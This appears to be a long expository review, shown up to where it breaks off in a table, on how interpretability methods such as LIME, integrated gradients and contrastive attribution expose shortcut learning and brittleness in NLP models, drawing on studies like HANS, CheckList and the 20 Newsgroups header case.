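# Using interpretability methods to find brittleness and failure modes in NLP models

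## Why a good test score can hide a brittle model

Natural language processing (NLP) models are machine-learning models that take human language as input or produce it. They range from small classifiers that sort reviews into positive and negative to the large language models behind chatbots. Interpretability is the study of what these models base their outputs on. One practical use is finding faults that standard tests miss. A model can do well on those tests and still fail when the text changes, and examining the basis of its predictions might reveal the fault before users run into it.

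Developers usually build a classifier from a collection of texts that people have labelled, which they split at random into a larger training set and a smaller held-out test set. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to bring its outputs closer to the training labels. This procedure doesn't specify how the model should arrive at a label, so the model can use any regularity that lowers the error. The developers then report accuracy, the share of test texts that the model labels correctly. Testing on held-out texts can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training texts, but not that it relies on an accidental pattern in the whole collection, because a random split leaves that pattern in both sets.

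In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to use location. Shape would also have fitted the training pictures, as would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, so the data gave the network no reason to prefer shape, the rule that people had in mind.

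A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. A shortcut is a decision rule based on such a correlation. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Data from the original source is called in-distribution, and data from the new source is called out-of-distribution. Brittleness is a tendency to fail when the input changes in ways that should not matter, or when the input is an unfamiliar example of the same task. A failure mode is a recurring kind of error with a common cause.

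### Two models with one score

Suppose a company trains a classifier on hotel reviews from one booking site. The site's form asks satisfied guests what they would tell a friend, so the word "friend" appears in nearly all the praise and hardly any of the complaints. Checking for that word is enough to label 95% of the reviews correctly in both the training and test sets. Model A uses only this word. Model B classifies reviews by what the guest wrote about the stay, and is also right 95% of the time, whether or not the word appears. The company then moves to a second site whose form doesn't ask that question. There the word is equally common in praise and complaints, and Model A is right only half the time.

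| Reviews | Model A gets right | Model B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, cue agrees with label (1,900) | 1,900 | 1,805 |
| Test set, cue misleads (100) | 0 | 95 |
| **Test accuracy** | **95%** | **95%** |
| New site, cue agrees with label (1,000) | 1,000 | 950 |
| New site, cue misleads (1,000) | 0 | 950 |
| **Accuracy on the new site** | **50%** | **95%** |

On the new site, model A does no better than chance. The old test set contained evidence of this weakness in the 100 reviews that A always gets wrong and B almost always gets right, but the average score hides it. Anyone could check those reviews separately, but only if they already suspected that the word "friend" was a problem.

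### Natural language inference, 2018 and 2019

Much of the early evidence that real models behave like model A comes from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). Two large datasets dominated the field: SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs, and the more varied MultiNLI (MNLI). To create the pairs in both datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis to fit each label.

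Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis, without the premise. It still labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly and 52–54% of MultiNLI's, whereas always giving the most common label would score about 35%. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so the classifier must have been relying on patterns in how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Workers often used "nobody" or "no" when they needed a contradiction, and tended to add a purpose or a cause when they needed a neutral sentence. Some cues may have come from the workers' instructions, in which the sample premise described two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment described animals outdoors. Across the dataset, "outdoors" and "animal" became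 signs of entailment.

In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a neural version of the test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their hypothesis-only model beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six of them. On SNLI it scored 69.0% against the baseline's 34.3%, and on another dataset it scored 86.6%, above the 80.6% of the best published system, which used both sentences. On the remaining four datasets it did no better than the baseline, so the defect is common but not universal. The defect also appears in a newer model. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), Christopher Roman Jaimes trained a small modern network on SNLI and got 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone.

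A one-sentence baseline is evidence about a dataset, but a model that reads both sentences may ignore the cues. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. One of the strongest systems of the day scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues took the gap as a sign of heavy reliance on the cues. It seems safer to conclude that there was some reliance, since a system that used only those cues would get almost none of the hard pairs right, and this one got nearly three quarters.

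McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, aimed at the models themselves. They guessed three rules of thumb that a model trained on MNLI might have picked up, each of which would lead it to answer "entailment":

- Lexical overlap: every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. This goes wrong on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
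- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

The HANS dataset contains 30,000 such pairs, generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on MNLI after training on it. On HANS, it got at least 95% of the pairs right for each rule when the rule pointed to the correct label. When the three rules pointed to the wrong label, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, while guessing would score 50%. An ordinary weakness in grammar would not produce such a lopsided result. The task was also reasonable for people. Linguists who took the test scored 97%, and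 crowd workers scored 76% overall, with about equal errors on both labels.

The training data explains why a model would learn these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. About half of the exceptions had a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could handle those with a second shortcut and keep the first. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's HANS score rose to nearly 100%, so the network could learn when the rules fail, but MNLI had few examples that required it.

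A follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, describes a real version of models A and B. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's held-out pairs. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor"), their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A developer who picked a copy by its MNLI score would have left its accuracy on the swapped pairs to chance.

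Some hidden failures have causes other than shortcuts. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, paired premises from SNLI's training set with copies in which one word was changed, so that a man holding a saxophone became a man holding an electric guitar. Every new word also occurred somewhere in the training data. Estimated human accuracy was 94.1% on these pairs, against 87.7% on the original test. Three neural systems lost between 11 and 36 points, depending on the system and its training data. One of them, ESIM, got 96.1% of the colour swaps right and 3.3% of the planet swaps. Its accuracy was 40.2% on word pairs that had never appeared as a contradiction in training and 98.5% on those that had appeared at least 100 times. Much of this looks like missing knowledge. Overlap also plays a part, because the new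 set consists mostly of contradictions whose two sentences are nearly identical, and a model that equates overlap with entailment does worst on those.

### Current language models

These systems are long out of date, and today's language models mostly take such tests without any training on the dataset. The old problem with the scores remains. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from MNLI pairs and gave what was left to eight current models. They measured how much of its lead over guessing each system kept:

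R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged text − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

The seven language models that answer directly, without a reasoning stage, kept between 36% and 70% on MNLI. The best of them gave roughly seven correct answers in ten on text with all its nouns removed. The same seven kept 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. The one reasoning model kept about the same on both, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

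To rule out the possibility that the models had simply seen MNLI during training, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). With the small words that carry the cues removed instead, such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free pairs. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, which complicates the comparison somewhat, but the reversal is hard to explain without the cues.

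The undamaged models scored 93–98% on the cue-free pairs, so they can draw the inference without a cue. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they are brittle, but it does show that a model would get much the same MNLI score without that ability.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports an outright failure in a recent model. The researchers trained OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts in which each topic had its own sentence pattern. The largest version completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern, but only 40% when the pattern came from another topic. It also scored 93% when the pattern stayed the same but words in it were replaced with their opposites. The researchers deliberately built the correlation between topic and pattern into the data, so the result shows that a modern model will learn such a shortcut when the data contains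 one. It doesn't show how often ordinary training data contains one, and the researchers' checks on models as released gave mixed results.

Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, show the same gap between score and robustness. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports two agents that both scored 64.0 on a benchmark's clean tasks, but one agent's score fell almost three times as much as the other's when the researchers altered the tasks. The sample was only 25 tasks per benchmark, so the exact ratio is uncertain. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that, on school mathematics problems, stronger models now cope well with rewording that preserves meaning, although every model still loses accuracy under some kind of change.

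### Testing behaviour from outside

Testers can find faults of this sort without looking inside the model. HANS and the Glockner test are both examples of behavioural testing, in which the tester deliberately chooses inputs and checks the outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this practice into a general procedure called CheckList, with accompanying software. The user works through a list of language abilities, such as vocabulary, negation, names, typing errors and the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple cases with known answers, such as "I didn't love the food" and its variants. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as naming a different city in a complaint about an airline. A directional test makes a change that should affect the output in a predictable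 way. For example, adding "You are lame" to the end of a message should not raise its sentiment score. Each test yields a failure rate, which is the share of cases where the model's output doesn't meet the expectation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the three commercial services failed 90–100% of the time. BERT had a benchmark accuracy of 92.7% but failed this test 84.8% of the time, while RoBERTa had a benchmark accuracy of 94.8% and failed 7.2% of the time. BERT was 91.5% accurate on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, so scoring those sentences separately would not have exposed the problem either.

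Microsoft's own team then spent about five hours with the method. Their model had been through many rounds of customer complaints and fixes, and they had in-house benchmarks for negation. They still found many bugs they had not known about.

In a controlled study, eighteen people with NLP experience each had two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received both the list and the tools for generating cases from templates. On average, they found 2.2, 5.5 and 6.2 bugs that they rated as worth fixing or more serious. The groups were small and the participants rated their own bugs, although a new rater who had written no tests reached nearly the same totals. Most of the gain came with the list alone. Testers who also had the tools produced 198 cases per test instead of 5, but found less than one additional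 bug on average. The unaided testers seem to have mainly lacked ideas about where to look.

Behavioural testing finds only the failures that someone thought to test for. An invariance test that added and removed the word "friend" would quickly expose model A, but no general list of language abilities would suggest testing that word. McCoy and colleagues had to guess their three rules before they could build HANS. Ribeiro and colleagues say that passing their simple fairness checks does not show that a model is fair.

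### Looking at what a prediction rests on

Interpretability methods promise to supply the missing suspicion. They fall into a handful of families:

- Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to a prediction.
- Data attribution gives such a score to each training example.
- A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property, say whether a sentence is negated, from a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.
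- A causal intervention changes part of that internal state and observes the effect on the output.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that people can put a name to each feature.
- An understandable model, such as a short rule list or a linear model with few terms, needs no separate explanation because a person can follow its decision rule directly.

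All but the last of these produce a description of the model, which can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computed. If a method marked "dirty" and "rude" as the reasons for model A's verdict on a bad review, most readers would find the explanation plausible, but it would be false. A faithful explanation would point to the absence of the word "friend", which looks absurd but is what the company needs to know. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that trustworthy methods could be used alongside benchmarks, because two models may behave identically through very different mechanisms.

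Supporters of interpretability make four claims for it. The first is that it reveals failures that test scores miss. In the hotel example, someone who examined model A would notice its reliance on "friend" before the move to the second site. The second is that it helps people correct training data and models, either by tracing that reliance to the reviews that taught it or by removing it from the network. The third is that it shows how far to trust a single prediction, so that one based on "friend" would be flagged while others were accepted. The fourth, which concerns the choice of model rather than its inspection, is that models people can understand generalise better to new data. The theory of generalisation also bears on this claim.

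## Case reports: faults found by scoring the words behind a prediction

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers reported faults in real models that they had found by scoring the words behind individual predictions. Much of this work used two feature attribution methods, LIME and integrated gradients. LIME requires only the model's inputs and outputs, while integrated gradients requires access to the model's internal calculations.

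### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour on damaged copies of the text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does:

1. It counts the distinct words in the text, d. It then draws a random number s between 1 and d, picks s words at random and deletes them wherever they occur. It makes 5,000 damaged copies like this.
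2. It sends each copy to the model and records the probability that the model gives to the label in question.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more words are missing.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, and that fits the heavily weighted copies most closely. A word's coefficient in this linear model is its score.

In symbols, the explanation of a text x is the simple model g that minimises

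L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model under study, z is a damaged copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros marking which words are left in it, and π(z) is its weight. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues simply forbid explanations with more than a fixed number of words. The weight of a copy with s of its d words missing is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²)

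where ν, the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls. Its default value is 0.25.

An introductory web post, *LIME* (2016), uses the sentence "I hate this movie". Suppose a classifier responds to some of the damaged copies as follows (the probabilities are invented, the weights come from the formula):

| Copy sent to the model | Words missing | Weight | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
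| I hate movie | 1 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| I this movie | 1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| I hate | 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| this | 3 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

If the other copies follow the same pattern, the fitted model is 0.50 + 0.40 × "hate" + 0.05 × "movie", and the user sees "hate" with a score of 0.40. Real models rarely follow such an exact pattern, so the linear model usually fits only approximately, and the weights then affect the scores.

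On simple models, LIME finds the words that the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words LIME should find, and it recovered more than 90% of them on average. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, with enough copies, LIME gives large scores to the words that decide the output of a small decision tree. They also found that changing the bandwidth, ν, can reverse the sign of a word's score. In one review, the word "came" counted against the predicted label with ν near 0.1 and in favour of it with ν above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose ν.

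LIME also scores only words that are in the text. Model A labels a hotel review as a complaint because the word "friend" is absent, and deleting other words never changes that label, so LIME would give every word in the review a score of zero. To see the fault, a developer would have to look at explanations for reviews that the model labels as praise.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed integrated gradients to fix a flaw in scoring inputs by their gradients. A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as one input number changes, and it can be zero for an input that matters. For example, suppose a network has a single input, and its output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output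 is 1 and not 0.

Integrated gradients adds up the slope along the whole straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score of input number i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. For real networks, 20 to 300 gradient calculations give a good enough approximation. A word enters a language network as a list of numbers, so its score is the sum over that list. The baseline for text is usually a sequence of blank words.

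The scores always add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

Σ IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with the full question and 0.1 with an empty one, methods such as integrated gradients divide the difference of 0.8 among the question's words. How they divide it is partly a matter of convention. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, where both inputs have a baseline of 0 and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the first input with the whole change in output. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be switched on, splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

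Sundararajan, Taly and Yan chose integrated gradients by listing properties that any good score should have, because they could not find an experiment that distinguished errors in the model from errors in the explanation. They also argued that theirs was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they derive the method from other sets of properties. Such proofs narrow the choice of method, but they can't show whether the scores help people find faults.

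### Header words in 20 Newsgroups

The standard example of a fault found with LIME comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it labelled 94% of the held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the post's header and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. According to the *LIME* post, the word also occurs in almost 20% of the test texts, only twice under Christianity. The test score could not reveal the problem because the header words predicted the class equally well in the test set.

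Ribeiro and colleagues tested this suspicion on 819 new web pages from each of the two classes. The classifier got 57.3% of them right, where guessing would get 50%. They trained a second classifier after removing many of the suspect words by hand. It scored 69.0% on the web pages but 88.6% on the newsgroup test set, below the original classifier, so a developer who chose by test score would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. Relying on the suspect words had therefore lowered accuracy outside the newsgroups, but it doesn't explain the whole drop. The second classifier still scored almost 20 points lower on the web pages than on the test set, either because some misleading words remained or because web pages differ from newsgroup posts in other ways. Ribeiro and colleagues later used both classifiers in experiments with people.

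LIME may not have been needed to find this fault. The user guide for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library that distributes the dataset, warns that classifiers easily overfit to the headers and would not generalise to other documents. A change note for the library, *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, lists "nntp", "posting" and "host" as three of the most informative features for many classifiers. A developer can find these by reading the weights of a simple classifier, though LIME has the advantage of also working on models whose weights nobody can read.

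### Questions that models barely read

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) made a more thorough case in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*. They studied three models, which answered questions about images, tables and passages of text. They used integrated gradients to score the words of each question, looked for important words with low scores and trivial words with high ones, and then wrote new questions to exploit these mismatches.

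The image model answered 61.1% of its validation questions correctly. It correctly answered "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". Integrated gradients attributed this answer mostly to a few words such as "how" and "bricks", and almost none of it to "symmetrical". Mudrakarta and colleagues therefore replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", and then asked how fast the bricks were speaking, and the model still answered "very" both times.

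To see how general this was, Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted all words from the validation questions except those that most often got the top score. With empty questions, the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy just by guessing from the picture. With only the word "color" left, it kept more than half, so the word added rather little. They got stronger evidence by replacing the subject of the question with ten nouns that consistently got low scores, such as "tweet" and "childhood". On average, the model gave the same answer as before to 75.6% of the questions it had answered correctly.

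Neural Programmer answers a question about a table by choosing a short sequence of operations to run on it. It was 33.5% accurate, the best result at the time for models trained only on final answers. For "which nation earned the most gold medals", the word "gold" triggered the model to take the first row as one of its operations. The answer was right because the table happened to list countries by rank. When Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the model on another team's altered versions of the tables, accuracy fell to 23%.

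The paper's best evidence comes from adding phrases to the questions that don't change their meaning. Some phrases, such as "in not a lot of words", contained words with high scores. Others, such as "answer this for me" and "do you know", contained words with low scores and served as a control.

| | Image model | Table model |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 61.1% | 33.5% |
| One phrase with high-scoring words | 31.7–35.5% | 10.0–23.5% |
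| Right with every such phrase | 19% | 3.3% |
| One phrase with low-scoring words | 49.8–55.7% | 29.5–32.3% |
| Right with every such phrase | 46.9% | 27.1% |

Any added phrase does some harm, but phrases with high-scoring words do much more. For the table model, comparing the combined figures is a little unfair because it sets four phrases against two, but the single phrases show the same pattern. The scores were therefore accurate enough for Mudrakarta and colleagues to predict where new errors would appear in these models.

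On the third task, the scores helped predict which attacks would succeed. Two other researchers had added misleading sentences to passages to fool reading-comprehension models. Mudrakarta and colleagues took 1,000 such cases, of which 508 fooled their model. When the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest. The difference is real but much too small for anyone to predict from it whether a given attack will work.

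The models above date from 2017 and 2018. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) repeats the phrase attack on two later image models. The strongest phrases lowered their accuracies from 53% and 48.8% to near what the models scored on empty questions, about 35% and 38%.

### Confident answers to meaningless questions

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) looks at the words that matter least to a prediction, whereas LIME and the phrase attacks look at those that matter most. It defines a word's importance as the drop in the model's confidence when that word is left out, and estimates this drop from the gradient to save time. Its procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word and rescores the rest for as long as the model's answer stays the same.

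A reading-comprehension model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short passage. When input reduction cut the question down to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across the validation sets, the reduced inputs averaged 2.3 words for this model, 1.5 for an NLI model trained on SNLI, and 2.3 for the same type of image model that Mudrakarta and colleagues studied. Confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third.

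Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers the original texts and the leftover words. With only the leftover words, people's scores fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on the reading task, from 76.1 to 40.6 on image questions, and from 76.4 to 27.7 on SNLI pairs whose correct label was entailment. When asked to choose between the leftover words and an equally short random selection of words from the same text, people split almost evenly on most tasks.

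In one reduction, the question asked where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage named both teams' practice grounds. The reduction removed "Broncos" first. The question then no longer showed which team it was about, yet the model's confidence stayed at around 0.9 until only a few words were left. Highlights on the original question would have been useful here, because they would have shown that "Broncos" had a low score. Another example is more worrying for anyone who relies on highlights. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" ranked as the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, after the removal of a single word that had been scored as unimportant.

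Input reduction changes inputs and measures the result, so the fault is more than an impression from the highlights. The fault is in the models' confidence. They gave no new wrong answers, because the procedure stops before the answer changes. Feng and colleagues argue that the models are overconfident because training never taught them to be unsure about nonsense. Shortcuts probably contribute too, at least for SNLI. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the reduced SNLI examples to a model of a different design, it chose the same label 81.3% of the time. Two designs could hardly agree so often unless something in the shared training data linked the leftover words to the label, and the one-sentence classifiers of 2018 had already found many such links.

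The result also applies to LIME, which tests a model on text with words missing. If models respond strangely to such text, LIME may partly measure that strange behavior rather than how the model handles the intact sentence.

### Rewriting rules that change the answer

Mudrakarta and colleagues added empty phrases to questions, which changed answers that should have stayed the same. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) automated the search for such faults, in which a harmless rewording changes the answer. Their software paraphrases each validation sentence by translating it into French or Portuguese and back, and keeps the paraphrases that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It then generalises each change into a search-and-replace rule, such as replacing "What" plus a noun with "Which" plus the same noun. It drops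 rules that preserve the meaning less than 90% of the time by an automatic measure, and picks a short list that breaks as many predictions as possible. The rules that pass a final check by a person are called SEARs.

A reading-comprehension model correctly gave the length of the Rhine as 1,230 km, but answered "more than 1,050,000" when the question ended with two question marks. Adding the second question mark made 3% of the model's correct answers wrong. In a sentiment classifier, changing "movie" to "film" made 2% of the correct predictions wrong, and changing "is" to "was" made 4% wrong. Four rewriting rules together did the same to more than 10% of the correct answers from a model that answers questions about images. One rule replaced "color" with "colour", and Ribeiro and colleagues attributed its effect to American spelling in the training data. They had firmer evidence for why a rule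 that made questions begin with "Which" caused errors, since no training question began with that word. Retraining with rewritten examples added to the data removed most of the errors.

The fullest account is Ribeiro's thesis, *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning* (2018), which also compares SEARs with rules written by hand by 26 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or NLP. The participants got immediate feedback on how many errors each rule caused. Their rules turned 3.0% of the image model's correct predictions into errors, and 3.3% of the sentiment classifier's, compared with 14.2% and 10.9% for SEARs. The automatic measure of meaning was unreliable, though. On average, the participants accepted only about 9 of the 20 rules proposed for the image model, compared with 17 of 20 for the sentiment classifier.

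These errors were all measured, so the faults certainly existed. But the SEARs method does not score words or examine what a prediction is based on. In the thesis, Ribeiro distinguishes LIME, which is meant to show why a model made a prediction, from SEARs, which show only whether rewording can break it. SEARs are an automated form of behavioural testing, and they found faults that LIME would have missed. For example, LIME deletes words from a question about the color of a tray, but it never changes "color" to "colour". The particular rules probably matter less for today's strongest models, which handled rewording well in the 2026 tests on school mathematics.

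### From a few explanations to a general claim

A confirmed case report proves that a fault exists and that someone found it by looking at explanations. The newsgroup and question-answering reports qualify because the researchers also measured errors on new or altered inputs, rather than relying on highlighted words alone. These reports show only that interpretability has sometimes revealed failures that test scores missed.

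These case reports don't show how often scoring words reveals a fault. None gives the number of models or explanations the researchers examined before they found something worth publishing, and a search that finds nothing rarely becomes a paper. The researchers were also unusually well qualified. Ribeiro and colleagues invented LIME, and two of the inventors of integrated gradients co-wrote the question-answering study. Case reports can't show how many faults inspection missed either, because nobody has a full list of the faults in a real model.

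There is a further gap between an explanation of one prediction and a statement about the model. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, set out to measure it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of film reviews and scored the words with SHAP, a relative of LIME that also works by hiding words. In one positive review, "memorable" had a score of 0.48 and "for" had a score of −0.02. A reader might conclude that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores function words such as "for" and "the". ExSum turns such a conclusion into a rule that states which words it covers and what range their scores should fall in. It then rates the rule on three measures:

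- Coverage is the share of all words in the data to which the rule applies.
- Validity is how often the scores of those words do fall in the stated range.
- Sharpness is high when the range is narrow enough to exclude most scores. It is roughly the chance that the score of a randomly chosen word would fall outside.

The first half of the reader's conclusion becomes a rule that words more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48. It covers 1.6% of words and holds for 3.1% of those. To make it hold for 90%, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, so the rule means little more than that positive words don't count against a positive verdict. The second half holds more often, but still only 64% of function words had scores between −0.05 and 0.05.

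Reading more explanations helped less than one might hope. Zhou and colleagues simulated readers who formed rules from 1, 10 or 30 explanations in three different ways. With one explanation, the rules were mostly wrong and varied greatly with the example. With ten, only one combination produced a rule that was valid more than 80% of the time. Readers who started with a firm belief about how the model should work did badly because the belief was wrong. Those who noted a separate range for every word they saw did best, but after 30 explanations they had more than 500 rules, and similar words often had very different ranges.

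The newsgroup finding holds up well by this standard. Ribeiro and colleagues started from a few highlights, then gathered much stronger evidence by counting how often "Posting" occurred and in which class, and by testing the classifier on data from elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues also wrote the best summary they could, using 300 reviews, purpose-built software and about three hours of effort. Its nine rules covered every word and were valid 89.4% of the time on new reviews, but their score ranges were so wide that randomly chosen scores would have fallen inside them about 74% of the time. Validity is also measured against the SHAP scores, which may themselves misdescribe the model. For example, the scores for function words leaned positive, which Zhou and colleagues traced to a bias in the model. Hiding the function words, as SHAP did, made sentences ungrammatical, and the model rated ungrammatical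 sentences more negatively.

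## Case reports: faults found inside large language models

A classifier gives each text one label, so there is only one prediction to explain. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, and adds one token to the text. A 200-word answer therefore takes at least 200 predictions, many of which have several acceptable outcomes. Before explaining a mistake, researchers have to decide which token was wrong and what the model should have written instead.

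Examining the words of the prompt may also fail to reveal the cause. A model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens, a step known as attention. Suppose a model invents a book title because it recognises the author's name. Word scores would be high for the name, but a correct answer would depend on the name too. Telling the two cases apart requires examining what the layers did with the name.

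### Why this token and not that one

Contrastive attribution turns a wrong answer into a narrower question: why did the model prefer this token to that one? Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied it to failures on four common benchmarks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find the first token at which the answer goes off course. Four language models each propose one, and people check the proposals on which at least two models agree.
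2. Find a contrast token, an alternative that puts the answer back on course when it replaces the wrong token.
3. Subtract the logits: Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(contrast token). Tan and colleagues kept only cases where Δℓ was above 1, which means that the model rated the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.
4. Divide Δℓ among the hidden states of the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeat this layer by layer down to the input tokens.

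The fourth step is layer-wise relevance propagation. In practice, the score of a hidden state h is h × ∂Δℓ/∂h, summed over its entries, with special rules for taking gradients through the nonlinear parts of the network. A token with a positive score favoured the error, and one with a negative score favoured the alternative. Anything that made both the error and the alternative likely cancels out in the subtraction. Recording the relevance passed between hidden states also gives a graph of where in the network the preference built up.

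A prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel plan for Japan without any commas. A 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt did not make the comma less likely in this model, but it did in a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The failures came from small Qwen3 models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters). The last column of the table shows the number of cases in which raters could see a reason for the error in the word scores or the graph.

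| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | With a usable token pair | Explained, among rated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 18 of 21 |
| GAIA2 | agent tasks with long inputs | 300 | 17.0% | not given |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 5 of 16 |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 24 of 34 |

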